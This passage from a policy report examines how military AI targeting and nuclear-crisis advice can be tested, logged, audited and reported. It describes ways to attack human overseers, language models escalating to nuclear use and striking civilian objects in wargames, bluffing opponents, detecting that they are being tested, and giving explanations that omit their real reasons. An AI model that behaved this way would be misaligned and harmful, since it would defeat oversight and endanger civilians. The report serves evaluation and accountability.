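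Attacks on operators have received less study. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, most of them at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025) that human oversight gives attackers a new target. They say effective overseers need to understand the system, have the power to intervene, control their own actions and intend to do the job properly. An attacker can undermine any of these, for example by manipulating the explanations on the screen, cutting the link that carries a stop command, or threatening or bribing the overseer.

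An enemy could also overload reviewers with decoys, leaving them only a few seconds for each nomination. A red team could measure the effect in an exercise by mixing known errors into a busy hour's nominations and counting how many of those errors the reviewers refuse. This would provide the missing figure for how often human reviewers catch errors, though reviewers who know about the exercise may be more alert than usual.

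### What the military programmes have found

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has tried crowdsourced red-teaming, in which many people probe a system for faults. It offered a financial bounty in a first exercise in spring 2024, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. For a second exercise, which ended in January 2025, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence recruited more than 200 participants, including clinicians and healthcare analysts (DefenseScoop, 2025). The participants tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice.

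The participants identified more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases", according to Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025). That is about four per participant, but the total does not show how many attempts people made or how serious each finding was. The exercise covered medicine, but its use of future users as testers would also suit a targeting cell, since a targeting officer may notice a dangerous recommendation that a software engineer would accept. Few outsiders could take part in such a test, however, because the data and plans are classified.

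DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme deals with weapons and vehicles. When DARPA announced it in March 2025, the agency acknowledged that the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The plan covers 24 months. After four months of preparation, red teams spend nine months attacking uncrewed ground vehicles in a series of exercises, then do the same with drones. The remaining time is for recording the lessons.

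Two features of the design should make the results more realistic. The red team has to consider effects on several sensors at once, including cameras and laser scanners on the vehicles and thermal cameras on the drones. It will also receive different amounts of information about the systems, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Keeping a model's internal details secret is a useful defence against attacks that depend on knowing them, but gives little protection if an attack works for a team that knows almost nothing.

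No SABER results appear to be public, and even good results would cover vehicles and drones, not headquarters software such as Maven. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that the defence company BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract to develop attack techniques and tools for the programme. The programme's partners include the operational test office, DOT&E, which has shrunk.

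### The first crisis simulations

Researchers outside the military have put language models into simulated crises, which are closer to wargames than to red-team attacks. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, make military and diplomatic decisions for invented nations in scenarios such as an invasion or a cyberattack.

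*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models escalated to a statistically significant degree at the start. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) are a little more cautious in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, writing that most of the models escalated, suddenly and in no reliable pattern. These models are several generations old, but a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later ones.

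If states put such models to military use, the models' unpredictable advice might make governments less willing to sign arms control agreements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* makes a stronger claim, inferring that nobody could realistically enforce an agreement because there is no way to verify that a model won't escalate catastrophically. That is too strong, because arms control agreements have worked by counting missiles and visiting sites, even though inspectors have never been able to verify what a president will decide in a crisis.

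Rivera and colleagues had no human players, so their results could not show whether people would have escalated less. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a two-move wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or state the team's actions directly. The written discussions contained little real exchange, and the models did not reflect differences in the players' backgrounds.

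### Kenneth Payne's nuclear crisis games

Longer games allow a model to build a reputation, bluff and respond to an opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, modelled loosely on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

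In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each action on a scale from -95 to 1,000, but the models saw only its description. Using tactical nuclear weapons scored at least 450. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, which replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

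Tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini deliberately chose it in one, a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Since Payne's count of all-out wars includes accidents, the counts for tactical use may include some as well.

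No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing badly. Payne suggests that training may make surrender harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring may be a simpler explanation. In each turn, the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession would therefore normally lose territory. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles and got an American promise not to invade Cuba. Payne's territory rule did not reward that kind of bargain.

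GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently under a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median peak escalation score rose from 175 to 900. If the six wins had been spread at random across the 12 games, all six would have fallen in the deadline games about 3 percent of the time. But the deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

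Even so, the result gives testers a good reason to run every scenario with and without a deadline. A headquarters that had tried GPT-5.2 only in open-ended exercises might have concluded that it was cautious, then seen it behave very differently in a crisis with an ultimatum. The opposing models made this mistake in the games. In one game, just before GPT-5.2 launched its nuclear campaign, Gemini predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often held back.

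The models also deceived each other. Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at high levels it went further than announced in 60 percent of cases. Bluffing an opponent is part of the game, so this is not evidence that a model would deceive the commander it advises. Staff would still need to know that a model may propose a bluff, because the enemy might take it seriously.

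Payne had no human players either. He argues that the models used nuclear weapons remarkably often because no state has used them in war since 1945, but this compares moves in a game with decisions that could kill millions. He also describes Lamparth and colleagues' study as finding models "significantly more aggressive" than people. That is stronger than their own summary, in which they report that the prompting method affected the result.

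### Strikes on civilian targets

A model can keep a war limited and still recommend an illegal strike. Tests of military language models mostly measure tactical success, according to *WARBENCH* (2026), and a test that awards points for enemy casualties does not reward a model for sparing a power station. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) instead measured which targets models chose. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played 90 multi-turn simulated crises set in three regions.

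Drinkall counted strikes on civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, and on dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and armed forces. He also assigned each strike an estimate of civilian deaths based on a figure from military doctrine. All three models attacked civilian objects, and the rate at which they broke the rule ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 percent by model. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average estimate of civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

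Because of that rise, a trial that stopped after the first few turns would have made the models look more careful than they were. The results also suggest that the choice of supplier partly determines how much civilian harm a planning tool will propose. But a real targeting cell has lawyers, a no-strike list and a commander who can refuse. The study measured what the models proposed and did not test how many of those proposals would be stopped at review.

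### 380,000 answers to nuclear questions

It is hard to tell a model's usual behaviour from chance with only 21 games or 90 simulations. Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and Scale AI, collected far more data by using separate prompts instead of long games. Scale AI sells AI to the US military and so has an interest in the subject. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team varied which country was deciding and how the text described the danger. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and China's DeepSeek-V3.2, answered 9,514 prompts five times each.

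In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The main measure, the share of answers that chose either nuclear option, ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers chose the nuclear threat. Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

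The models often gave different answers when the researchers repeated a prompt. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers had shuffled the order of the options each time, but an option's position had only a small effect on the escalation answers.

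Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it recommended nuclear use more often than any other model. It also recommended no escalation most often. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it refused to cooperate in the nuclear arms control scenarios more often than five of the other seven models.

The models' recommendations varied greatly with the country they were advising. They chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser would take them into account. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether experts would have varied less.

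The list of options may have led models to choose force in some answers. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. All 14 arms control answers proposed cooperating on conditions, which the original choice between cooperating and refusing had left out. The researchers could match most of the models' alternatives to an option on the original list, so the main results probably still hold, but some of the apparent refusal to cooperate came from the limited choice of answers.

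### From a game to a crisis

Together, the studies show how a single model behaves in several set-ups. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, on the last move of a game between two invented nations. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons. Launching them guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation, and the prompt mentioned neither civilians nor ethics. There were three scenarios and four languages, with 30 runs for each combination.

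| Study | The model's task | What the set-up favoured | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | The more forceful side gained territory | Reached tactical nuclear use in 64% of its games |
| Touchent | Make the final move of a game | A launch guaranteed victory | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs, depending on the condition |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options | No score | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

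Depending on which of these figures is used, GPT-5.2 could look like a reckless adviser or a cautious one. The studies don't contradict each other, because each tested the model under different rules. But none of the results can be applied to a headquarters with other rules, tools and questions. At most, they support narrow claims of the kind Richard and colleagues propose for agents.

Small changes to a prompt can also greatly change a model's behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of Touchent's English runs when it was already winning, and in none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all reasoning in English, the launch rate rose to 93 percent, although the strategic situation was the same. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.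 An allied headquarters could therefore get different advice from the same model after translating its standard prompt, and would have to test each language separately.

Using invented countries also limits what a game can show. It prevents a model from repeating what it has read about a real crisis, but it also removes information that would affect the model's advice, such as a country's nuclear policy. In Jensen and colleagues' review of a sample of answers, a quarter of those given on China's behalf referred to its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

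A model may also detect that it is in a test. Its training text includes exam questions, wargames and articles about AI safety, so a neat menu of options or invented names may give the test away. This could bias the result in either direction, because the model may act with more restraint than in real use if it detects a safety test, or launch an attack more readily if it treats the scenario as a board game, as peaceful people may when they play Risk.

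Touchent's study offers indirect evidence that labelling a crisis as a game affects how models respond. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Touchent then presented the decision as a move in an academic game, and all nine models took part. This doesn't establish that they recognised a test, which none of these crisis studies set out to measure.

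A model's safety score could be badly distorted if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose that a model recognises a test in 80 percent of runs, and gives dangerous advice in 1 percent of those runs and 10 percent of the others. The measured failure rate would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 percent, while staff using the model for real work would face 10 percent. Testers could look for such a gap by hiding the same decision in a routine day's messages, in the formats staff use, and comparing the answers with those from an obvious test. If the answers differ, the disguised test is probably the better guide to real use. Matching answers don't rule out a gap, because the model may have recognised both tests.

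These studies also tested commercial models, most of which have newer successors, rather than the versions that armed forces use. Military versions may have different training, instructions and documents. Scale AI, for example, adapted Meta's Llama 3 into a planning model called Defense Llama, according to Drinkall. Such changes could reduce the failures by teaching the model the rules of engagement, or add to them by training it to refuse less. In most of the games, the model also decided alone, with no officer to overrule it.

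### What a failure in a game is worth

These objections weaken the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure. A model may behave well in 1,000 simulated crises only because testers missed the scenarios in which it fails, and a real crisis may differ from all of them. But if the model recommends bombing a hospital even once, that disproves the claim that it never would, even if the simulation is flawed. A failure also gives engineers something specific to investigate.

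A failure in a game counts against a fielded system only if the same behaviour would also be a failure in real use. Touchent's launches are weak evidence of bad judgement, because in the prompt the model's leaders expected it to win and launching was the surest way to do so. They are better evidence that some models will pursue a narrow objective to a terrible conclusion unless someone states the limits. This matters to staff who write objectives for planning software, because they may leave out a limit that any human officer would take for granted.

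The inconsistent answers in Jensen and colleagues' study are probably the finding that best carries over to real crises, because the problem does not depend on whether the model treats the scenario as real. Suppose that a model recommends a nuclear threat in one answer out of five, and three allied headquarters each ask it the same question once. There is a 48 percent chance that it will recommend the threat to some but not all of them, and each would see only a single confident recommendation. As a simple precaution, the software could ask the model several times and show the officer how the answers were split, although a unanimous answer could still be wrong.

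A unit that learns of a failure like this can repeat the scenario on its own system, with its own prompts and documents. If the failure recurs, commanders can restrict the system to other tasks until engineers have fixed it. If it doesn't, the unit can keep the scenario and run it again after each update. Repeating published scenarios takes little work, since Payne has published his code and Jensen and colleagues have published their prompts. But developers may train later models on these scenarios, deliberately or not, so testers also need unpublished variants that a model could not have memorised.

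A red team's failure to break a system can also be useful evidence, depending on how hard the team tried. If ten skilled people with full access to a model spend six months trying to make it hide a target and fail, the attack is probably difficult, but a failure by two people who spent an afternoon typing questions shows very little. The red team's report should therefore state who attacked the system, for how long, with what access and which attacks they tried, so that a commander can judge whether a real enemy is likely to do better.

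## Records, audits and incident reporting

Once a system is in service, the best evidence about it is the record of what it and its operators did. An audit is an independent examination of these records and of how staff use the system. In monitoring, staff watch the system as it works and can still step in. An investigation is a search for the cause after harm has occurred.

An officer in a targeting cell is monitoring the software when they notice that nominations have doubled overnight and ask why. Inspectors are auditing it when they pull 100 of last quarter's approvals, including many that drew no complaints. The military inquiry into the Minab school strike is an investigation.

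Audits can find errors that nobody has noticed. In the earlier illustration, a reviewer who receives 200 nominations an hour approves about 185, of which four are wrong. An inspector who draws 100 such approvals at random has about an 89 percent chance of including at least one wrong one. An investigation would find those errors only if somebody reported the harm. But the inspector needs a way to find out what each target really was without relying on the software's label.

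The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, the Coons-Reed bill behind the U.S. Senate committee's text, would write Directive 3000.09's monitoring requirement into law. Like the directive, it exempts systems "that are not weapon systems", which may exclude much staff software. It also exempts operator-supervised defences against saturation attacks, probably including Patriot. The directive excuses those defences only from senior review.

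### What a log has to contain

An outsider can reconstruct a decision only from a log that covers what the system received, what it did with it and what the officer saw. Suppose that at 14:06 a planning agent recommends an air strike on a warehouse, which it has identified as a drone workshop. A major approves the recommendation and a commander orders the strike. Two days later, an aid agency reports that half the building was its food store. (The case is invented.)

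| What the log records | Entry for the warehouse | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and memory | Version 4.2, with a copy of its memory at 14:06 | Whether testers approved this version |
| Inputs | A satellite image from 11:40, drone video from 13:50, a database entry 26 months old | Whether the data were good enough |
| Sources consulted | Four sources replied; the register of aid sites timed out | What the agent did not know |
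| Options | Showed two strike plans; dropped "watch for 24 hours" | Whether the software narrowed the choice |
| Officer's view and time | One screen open for 48 seconds; the tab with the data's age stayed closed | What the major could have noticed |
| Approval | Major at 14:09, commander at 14:20 | Who was responsible, and under which rules |
| Outcome | Hit at 15:02; aid agency's report added two days later | Whether the recommendation was right |

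If the command recorded only the approval, the file would show that two officers with the proper authority approved a strike on a drone workshop. Investigators would learn about the food store from the aid agency. They might well blame the major for carelessness and recommend more training.

The full log, unlike the approval record, shows that the register timed out. Auditors could then look for other recommendations with the same gap. If the register was unreachable from 13:30 to 16:00 and the agent made 31 recommendations in that time, officers could recheck any of those targets that aircraft had not yet struck.

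The dropped option also matters. Watching for a day might have shown aid lorries arriving, but the commander could not choose to do so because the screen never showed that option.

Auditors can also use a full log to rerun the decision. They need many runs because a model may answer differently each time. If it recommends the strike in 19 of 20 runs without the register's reply, but in only 2 of 20 with it, the outage very probably changed the recommendation. The auditors must give the model the saved replies from each source, since the live sources will have changed. They also need the original model, which a commercial supplier may have retired.

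The outcome is probably the entry most often missing from the logs, because combat assessment concentrates on whether the strike put the target out of action. U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would create a Pentagon office to coordinate assessments of civilian harm. The office's findings could supply the missing entries if someone linked them to the logs.

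### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

The agent might also have written that it recommended the strike because the drone video showed men carrying aircraft parts. That may not be the actual reason, because a language model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches the computation behind the recommendation.

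Experiments have shown that a model's explanation of its answer can omit what influenced it. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. In a 2025 Anthropic study, researchers added hints to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about a quarter of the cases where it had changed the answer.

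Both studies used models that are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Attackers can also manipulate the output of explanation tools to hide the real reasons for a model's decision, according to research cited by Ditz and colleagues.

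An auditor can test an agent's explanation by changing the inputs. If the agent still recommends the strike in 19 of 20 runs without the drone video, the video was not necessary for the recommendation, even if the agent wrote that it was. This does not prove that the video had no influence, because the satellite image might have been enough by itself. To check, the auditor would have to remove each source separately and then in combination, which takes many runs.

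The explanation still belongs in the log because the major read it and may have relied on it, and because auditors can check its factual claims, such as whether the video shows any aircraft parts. But it could displace better evidence. Kelly's bill would require records of "decision logic" but does not define the term, so a contractor might try to comply by saving the model's explanations. A requirement to keep enough data to rerun the decision would be harder to satisfy with explanations alone.

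### Who can audit, and what auditors have found

The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department and has staff with security clearances, but is not fully independent of it. By law, the defence secretary can stop an audit that involves operational plans or intelligence if stopping it is necessary for national security, and Congress must then be notified. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

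GAO is more independent of the Pentagon because it works for Congress, but it can only recommend changes. Congress decides what GAO must examine regularly. A section of the Senate's defence bill, as listed by Bill Sponsor, would repeal GAO's duty to review missile defence purchases, although committees could still ask for such reviews. The committees can call witnesses and withhold money, but they have few staff who could interpret an AI agent's log.

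Published audits have dealt mostly with management. In 2020 the inspector general's office found that some Pentagon units and contractors working on AI did not consistently set up their systems to generate activity reports or check their networks for unusual activity. GAO reported in 2022 that the department's process could not ensure that its inventory of AI work was complete, and in 2023 that the department had no department-wide guidance on buying AI.

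These findings matter for targeting because nobody can audit a system that is missing from the inventory or keeps no record of its activity. But they do not show how often AI-assisted recommendations are wrong. No published audit appears to have traced a sample of such recommendations from the data to the outcome, though classified audits may have.

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. Strike logs contain intelligence sources and operational plans, so few outsiders can read them. Independent researchers such as Airwars, and the UN experts who examined the Minab strike, work mainly from evidence on the ground. They can establish that a strike hit a school, but rarely why the software or the staff put the building on a target list.

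The supplier and the armed forces also each hold only part of the evidence. The supplier knows how it trained the model but may not see how the armed forces use it, as the court found in Anthropic's case. The armed forces have the usage records but may have no right to inspect the training data. The Senate's defence bill includes sections on an AI "functional bill of materials", which would presumably list a system's components, and on sourcing requirements for AI outputs. These sections might give auditors some of the information they need from the supplier and the armed forces.

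Auditors also depend on the command they are auditing, because its staff decide which records to keep and help to find them. In March 2025, for example, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth discussed strikes on Yemen in a group chat on the Signal messaging app. When the inspector general investigated his use of Signal, the messages available from his phone were incomplete because the app had deleted some automatically. The inquiry relied instead on the transcript published by *The Atlantic*, whose editor had been added to the chat by mistake.

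Allies have some leverage, since American forces use their bases and NATO has its own version of Maven. A host government could require access to logs before allowing strikes to be flown from its territory. It would probably have to accept summaries, because the full logs might reveal other countries' intelligence. A summary would still be useful if it gave the share of recommendations that officers refused and the number of recommendations that later proved wrong.

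### Proposals for reporting incidents

Audits are periodic, so a command may repeat a fault for months before inspectors arrive. Incident reporting is meant to warn others sooner. The Senate committee's defence bill would provide "a centralized incident reporting repository", according to the committee's summary, quoted in Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The idea probably comes from Kelly's bill, since Liang reports that the committee adopted substantial parts of it.

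Kelly's version would collect reports of malfunctions that affect the use of force, unexpected behaviour and failures in the interaction between people and machines. It would also cover any case in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if no one attacked the target. An officer who refused the warehouse strike after finding the food store would therefore have an incident to report. The bill would require the Pentagon to model its reporting on aviation safety reporting where practicable.

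The House's proposed AI incident reporting programme appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It covers AI systems that cause unintended harm, operate outside approved limits, seriously degrade a mission or could foreseeably have caused significant harm, as well as weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Regelbrugge (2026), in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, calls the programme the first of its kind but notes many details remain vague.

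A Pentagon official would sort the reports by whether they need a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For the most serious group, the department would have to write a plan to correct the fault and confirm that any fixes in the plan were in place "before continued operational use". This is the strongest provision in any of the proposals, because a report could lead to a pause in use. But the clause has no exception for air defence, where a pause may be more dangerous than continued use.

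The House programme would give analysts timely access to relevant logs, but this helps only if the logs have been kept. A separate section would require the Pentagon to write rules on auditability and traceability for weapons and for AI that recommends or influences the use of force. The rules would therefore cover targeting software, although the department would decide how much record-keeping to require.

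The most explicit logging requirement is in a separate U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S.4656), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June. Under the bill, a senior official could not approve high-consequence AI for operations until the department had put logging, auditability and record-keeping in place. The records would have to be good enough to support oversight and investigation. High-consequence AI includes software that recommends targets for lethal strikes, so the bill would cover the warehouse agent.

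Gillibrand's bill would also require suppliers of advanced models to report stolen model weights, foreign attempts to gain access, a compromised supply chain or poisoned data within 72 hours. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised autonomous action. The Pentagon would then have another seven days to notify the armed services committees.

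These deadlines begin when the supplier discovers the problem, but a supplier that cannot see classified use may never discover that its model recommended bombing a food store. The definition of worrying behaviour refers to risks to national security and to the department's operations, personnel and systems, but does not mention civilians. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) also concludes that Congress's efforts leave important gaps in protecting civilians.

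It is unclear how much of the House or Senate text will survive in the final defence act.

### What aviation does differently

The American Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to pass on warnings from near misses, after a crash that such a warning might have prevented. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an approach instruction and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

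The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. NASA removes names and other identifying details before publishing a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

| | Kelly's bill | House programme | Gillibrand's bill | US aviation |
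|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | People in the Pentagon, under its procedures | Pentagon staff and contractors | Suppliers of advanced AI models | Anyone in aviation, voluntarily |
| Near misses | Included | Included | Some, such as attempted theft | Included |
| Who collects reports | The Pentagon | A Pentagon official | A Pentagon under secretary | NASA, not the regulator |
| Protection for the person reporting | No reprisal against operators who raise concerns | No retaliation for a good-faith report | None specified | Anonymity, and usually no penalty |
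| Who outside learns of it | Congress, in classified briefings twice a year | Congress, in an unclassified annual report | Congress, within seven days of a report | The public, through a database |

The main difference is who collects the reports. Under the House programme, an analyst reports a near miss to an official in the analyst's own department. The law would forbid retaliation, but a captain may doubt that protection when the report embarrasses a general. An outside body with security clearances could take on NASA's role. Congress would have to create one or give the job to an existing agency, and the Pentagon would have to trust it with classified reports.

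Aviation reporting also works partly because pilots usually notice a near miss, but an analyst who approves a wrong target may never find out. In the reviewer example, the cell could immediately report the six bad nominations that the reviewer refuses each hour as near misses. The four bad ones that the reviewer approves go unreported unless someone later discovers the error.

The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of safety. If the reviewer improves and catches eight of the ten bad nominations, reports rise from six to eight an hour while wrong approvals fall from four to two. A commander who treated the rise as a sign of failure might push the staff to report less. Random audits are useful alongside reports because they can find errors that nobody reported.

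### Security and candour

An enemy has good reason to steal detailed logs. A stolen log of the warehouse strike would reveal which sensors were in use, how old the database was and what evidence was enough for a recommendation. An enemy could use it to hide real workshops or make a harmless building look like a workshop. Ditz and colleagues analyse human oversight with STRIDE, a standard checklist of security threats. The checklist includes information disclosure, tampering and repudiation, in which a person denies an action and no record can prove otherwise.

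Keeping fewer records reduces the risk of disclosure but makes it easier for people to deny their actions. It is better to keep full records and limit who can read them. The command could encrypt the logs, store the intelligence sources separately and require two people to open a complete file. The logs could still be stolen, but the targeting system already holds most of the same information, so they add to an existing risk rather than creating a new one.

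Engineers can make tampering with records visible by using a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from data. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it, so *h*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁), where *e*ₙ is the new entry and H is the function that calculates the fingerprint. If someone changes 48 seconds to 480 in one entry, that entry's fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An inspector outside the command who holds a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the change. The method cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system recorded everything it should have.

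The objection about candour is harder to answer. An officer who knows that the log records how long a screen is open may leave it open to look careful. Staff may stop typing doubts into the system and discuss them by phone, so the record looks tidier but omits those doubts. If prosecutors or promotion boards can read every comment, junior officers have good reason to write as little as possible.

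American military aviation has a partial solution. After a serious crash, a safety board can promise witnesses that the armed forces will not use their statements to discipline them. A separate board gathers evidence for legal and public purposes without access to those confidential statements. AI records could be divided the same way. Any authorised investigator could see the automatic log, while voluntary accounts of near misses would go only to people working to prevent further incidents.

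Protection for people who report incidents needs limits, or an officer could escape punishment for a deliberate attack on civilians by reporting it first. The House text protects a person only from action "on the basis of that report alone", so prosecutors could still use the automatic log if the command had kept it.

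## Nuclear command as the hardest case

Incident reports let people learn from errors they survived. There are few such errors in nuclear command, and a single uncorrected one could kill millions. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive in less than half that time. In those minutes, staff have to detect the launch, judge whether the warning is real and reach the president, who may have less than ten minutes left to choose a response.

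There is also very little real data, because no state has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles. Engineers have to build and test warning systems using test flights, space launches and simulations. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, from the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, warns that no current simulation can capture the whole of nuclear command in a real crisis. By the earlier 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 3,000 crises without a false attack report to show that a system produces one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 crises.

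According to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026), AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now, though work continues in areas such as cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

### Keys, codes and two kinds of sensor

Two-person control means that nobody can carry out a critical step alone. In an American missile bunker, two officers check that a launch order is authentic and then turn their switches at the same moment. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both, and normally a crew in a second bunker has to send the same command. This guards against a rogue officer, and against an honest mistake if the two officers check separately. Two-person control does not apply to the president's decision. Officers verify the president's identity, but nobody else has to agree with the order.

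Permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, where small numbers of American guards looked after bombs on allied soil. Higher commanders hold the codes, and later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. The lock is a fail-safe because a weapon that never receives its code stays unusable. However, an enemy who kills the people with the codes may also prevent retaliation.

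The third safeguard protects the decision rather than the weapon. Before treating a warning as real, American staff look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile once it has risen above their horizon, which can be ten minutes later. Either can be wrong. In 1960, an American radar in Greenland reported the rising moon as a missile attack, but the moon does not resemble a rocket's exhaust in infrared.

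Suppose that satellites and radar each raise ten false alarms a year, each lasting ten minutes. If the errors are independent, a satellite alarm and a radar alarm will overlap about once in 260 years. But if one satellite alarm in 100 comes from a fault that also affects the radar reports, such as an error in the computer that combines them, false confirmation will occur about once every ten years. The safeguard therefore depends on keeping the two sources separate until people compare them.

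### The false alarms at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Senior officers held an emergency conference, fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him aboard.

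NORAD's staff contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, and none had detected a launch. It took them about six minutes to establish that the attack was not real. Data for a simulated attack had entered the live warning computer during software testing. NORAD later built a separate test centre so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live system.

The next false alarm, which had a different cause, came early on 3 June 1980. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews started their engines. The duty staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's screens showed an attack as well. The reports were inconsistent, and the sensor sites again had nothing to report.

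Three days later the alarm recurred while engineers were trying to find the fault. The cause turned out to be a 46-cent computer chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other headquarters to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip sometimes turned a zero into a two. Engineers changed the format of the test messages and added error-checking codes, which let the receiving computer detect that a message had changed on the way.

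Both times, officers caught the error by checking the original sources instead of relying on the display. In 1980, it also helped that different headquarters were seeing different things, a clue that a single merged picture would have hidden.

### Stanislav Petrov in 1983

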